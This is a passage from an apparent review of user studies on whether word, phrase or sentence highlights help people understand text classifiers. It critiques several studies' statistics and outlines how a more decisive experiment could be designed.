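| Film reviews | none | 87% | 35 |
| Film reviews | words | 80% | 35 |
| Film reviews | sentences | 84% | 35 |
| Wikipedia articles | none | 62% | 38 |
| Wikipedia articles | words | 61% | 52 |
| Wikipedia articles | sentences | 65% | 34 |

Zafar and colleagues also combined accuracy and speed into one measure, the information that a worker's labels provide per second. On the Wikipedia articles, it was 0.0018 bits with highlighted sentences, 0.0007 with highlighted words and 0.0014 without highlights.

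*Grouping Words and Phrases to Explain the Decisions of Text Classifiers* describes the improvement from words to sentences as significant, but its own tests do not support this. It required a p-value below 0.017 because it made several comparisons. The difference in accuracy between sentences and words had a p-value of 0.03 on the film reviews and 0.10 on the Wikipedia articles. The tests also treated every label as independent, although each worker gave 50 labels, so the real uncertainty is greater.

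The only significant result was the overall difference between the three conditions on film reviews. The largest gap was between highlighted words and no highlights, so the clearest finding is that highlights can make people worse at an easy task. The researchers suggest that explanations may be more useful when the task is hard, as it was with the Wikipedia articles.

The workers labelled the texts themselves instead of predicting BERT's output. Zafar and colleagues argue that this makes little difference because BERT was nearly always right. But for the same reason, the results cannot show whether the workers understood BERT or only the text.

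Sentence scores were also less precise than token scores. When the researchers removed text from film reviews in order of importance, BERT's prediction changed after they removed 15% of the text using token scores, but only after 61% using sentence scores. One reason is that the important words are often spread across many sentences. Highlighted sentences may be easier to read, but they show less clearly which words mattered.

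### Finding the better classifier and fixing mistakes

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave participants two tasks besides guessing the class. In one, participants saw the evidence that two classifiers had used for the same label and chose the more reasonable classifier. On Amazon reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlights. On abstracts that both classifiers had labelled correctly, LRP scored 0.24 with spans and −0.01 with words. On abstracts that both had labelled incorrectly, no method was clearly best.

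The participants' comments and choices show why a readable explanation can mislead. When two explanations were of similar quality, they preferred the one with more pieces of evidence. They also marked down spans that began or ended at odd places in a sentence. Phrases from a parser would avoid these odd breaks, but they could make a poor classifier look more reasonable.

In the other task, people tried to find the correct class of a text that the classifier was unsure about. They saw evidence for and against its label, but not the text. On the abstracts, LRP scored 0.17 with spans and −0.06 with words. On misclassified texts, every method had a negative score, so people tended to accept the classifier's mistakes.

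### Using phrases to explain a puzzling word

Phrases can also help explain word scores instead of replacing them. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied classifiers that score each word of a product review separately. Some scores look wrong at first. For example, "problems" counts as positive because many satisfied customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems".

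The study divided 300 people into six groups and asked them whether the classifier treated such words as positive or negative. People given no help were right half the time, no better than guessing. Typical phrases containing the word significantly improved people's answers, but whole example reviews did not. People did best when they saw phrases or reviews together with a chart showing how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews. The chart alone also improved answers, but people did not find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no help. None of the aids made people more confident.

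This is good evidence that phrases can help people make sense of a word score, but weaker evidence that they help people understand the classifier. Qu and colleagues took the phrases from the training reviews and used a language model to select those with a clear sentiment. But the classifier counts "problems" as positive in both "problems with" and "no more problems". A reader who sees only the second phrase could wrongly conclude that the classifier accounts for negation.

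### What teachers preferred

In InterpretCC, each group of inputs has its own small network. Swamy and colleagues asked 56 teachers to rate its explanations, but the study used records of students' activity in an online course, not text. The teachers saw predictions of whether four students would pass or fail, with explanations from four methods. Two were versions of InterpretCC, one using single features and the other using groups based on research into learning habits. The ratings ran from 1 to 5:

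| Criterion | Single features | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.88 | 3.53 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.78 | 3.36 |
| Helps with giving feedback | 3.77 | 3.37 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.10 |
| Conciseness | 3.68 | 3.72 |
| Overall | 3.78 | 3.41 |

Groups scored higher than single features only on conciseness, and only by 0.04. Single features scored higher on every other measure, though their lead on usefulness was not statistically significant.

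One example suggests why the teachers preferred single features. For a student whom both versions predicted would fail, the single-feature version showed how quickly the student retried quizzes and how long they spent on problems. The grouped version showed a falling score for "proactivity", the average of two measures of how early the student watched the videos. A teacher can discuss time spent on problems with a student more easily than an average score for proactivity. The weakness may be in the averaging and the chosen groups rather than in grouping in general.

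The ratings measure only the teachers' preferences. Swamy and colleagues did not tell the teachers which students had passed, and did not ask them to predict anything or choose how to help the students. They also note that how they presented the explanations may have influenced the ratings. It is unclear how far the results apply to text, where a single word usually means less by itself than a feature like "time spent on problems" does.

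### What a decisive study would need

A better test of groups would include many of the classifier's errors. If the classifier is wrong on half the texts, as in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study, someone who simply judges the sentiment correctly will match its output only half the time. Any improvement on that would have to come from the explanation.

The words, phrases and sentences should also cover the same amount of text, as the highlights in *More Than Words* did. Their scores should come from the same method, because otherwise a difference between LIME and LRP could be mistaken for a difference between words and phrases. Random spans of equal length would show how much people learn just from seeing more readable pieces of text.

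Participants should predict how the classifier will label a new text without seeing an explanation of that text, because a telling phrase in the explanation could give away the answer. For example, they could study several explanations that involve "not bad" and then predict the label of a review containing "not good". Asking which explanation they preferred would still be worthwhile, as long as the study reported those answers separately.

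Such a study would have to be larger than the existing ones. It would need about 1,440 independent answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 84%, the gap between words and sentences on film reviews, at the usual 5% significance level. Zafar and colleagues collected 650 answers for words and 750 for sentences. Because answers from the same person tend to be similar, the study would actually need more than 1,440, and recruiting more people would help more than asking each person for more answers.
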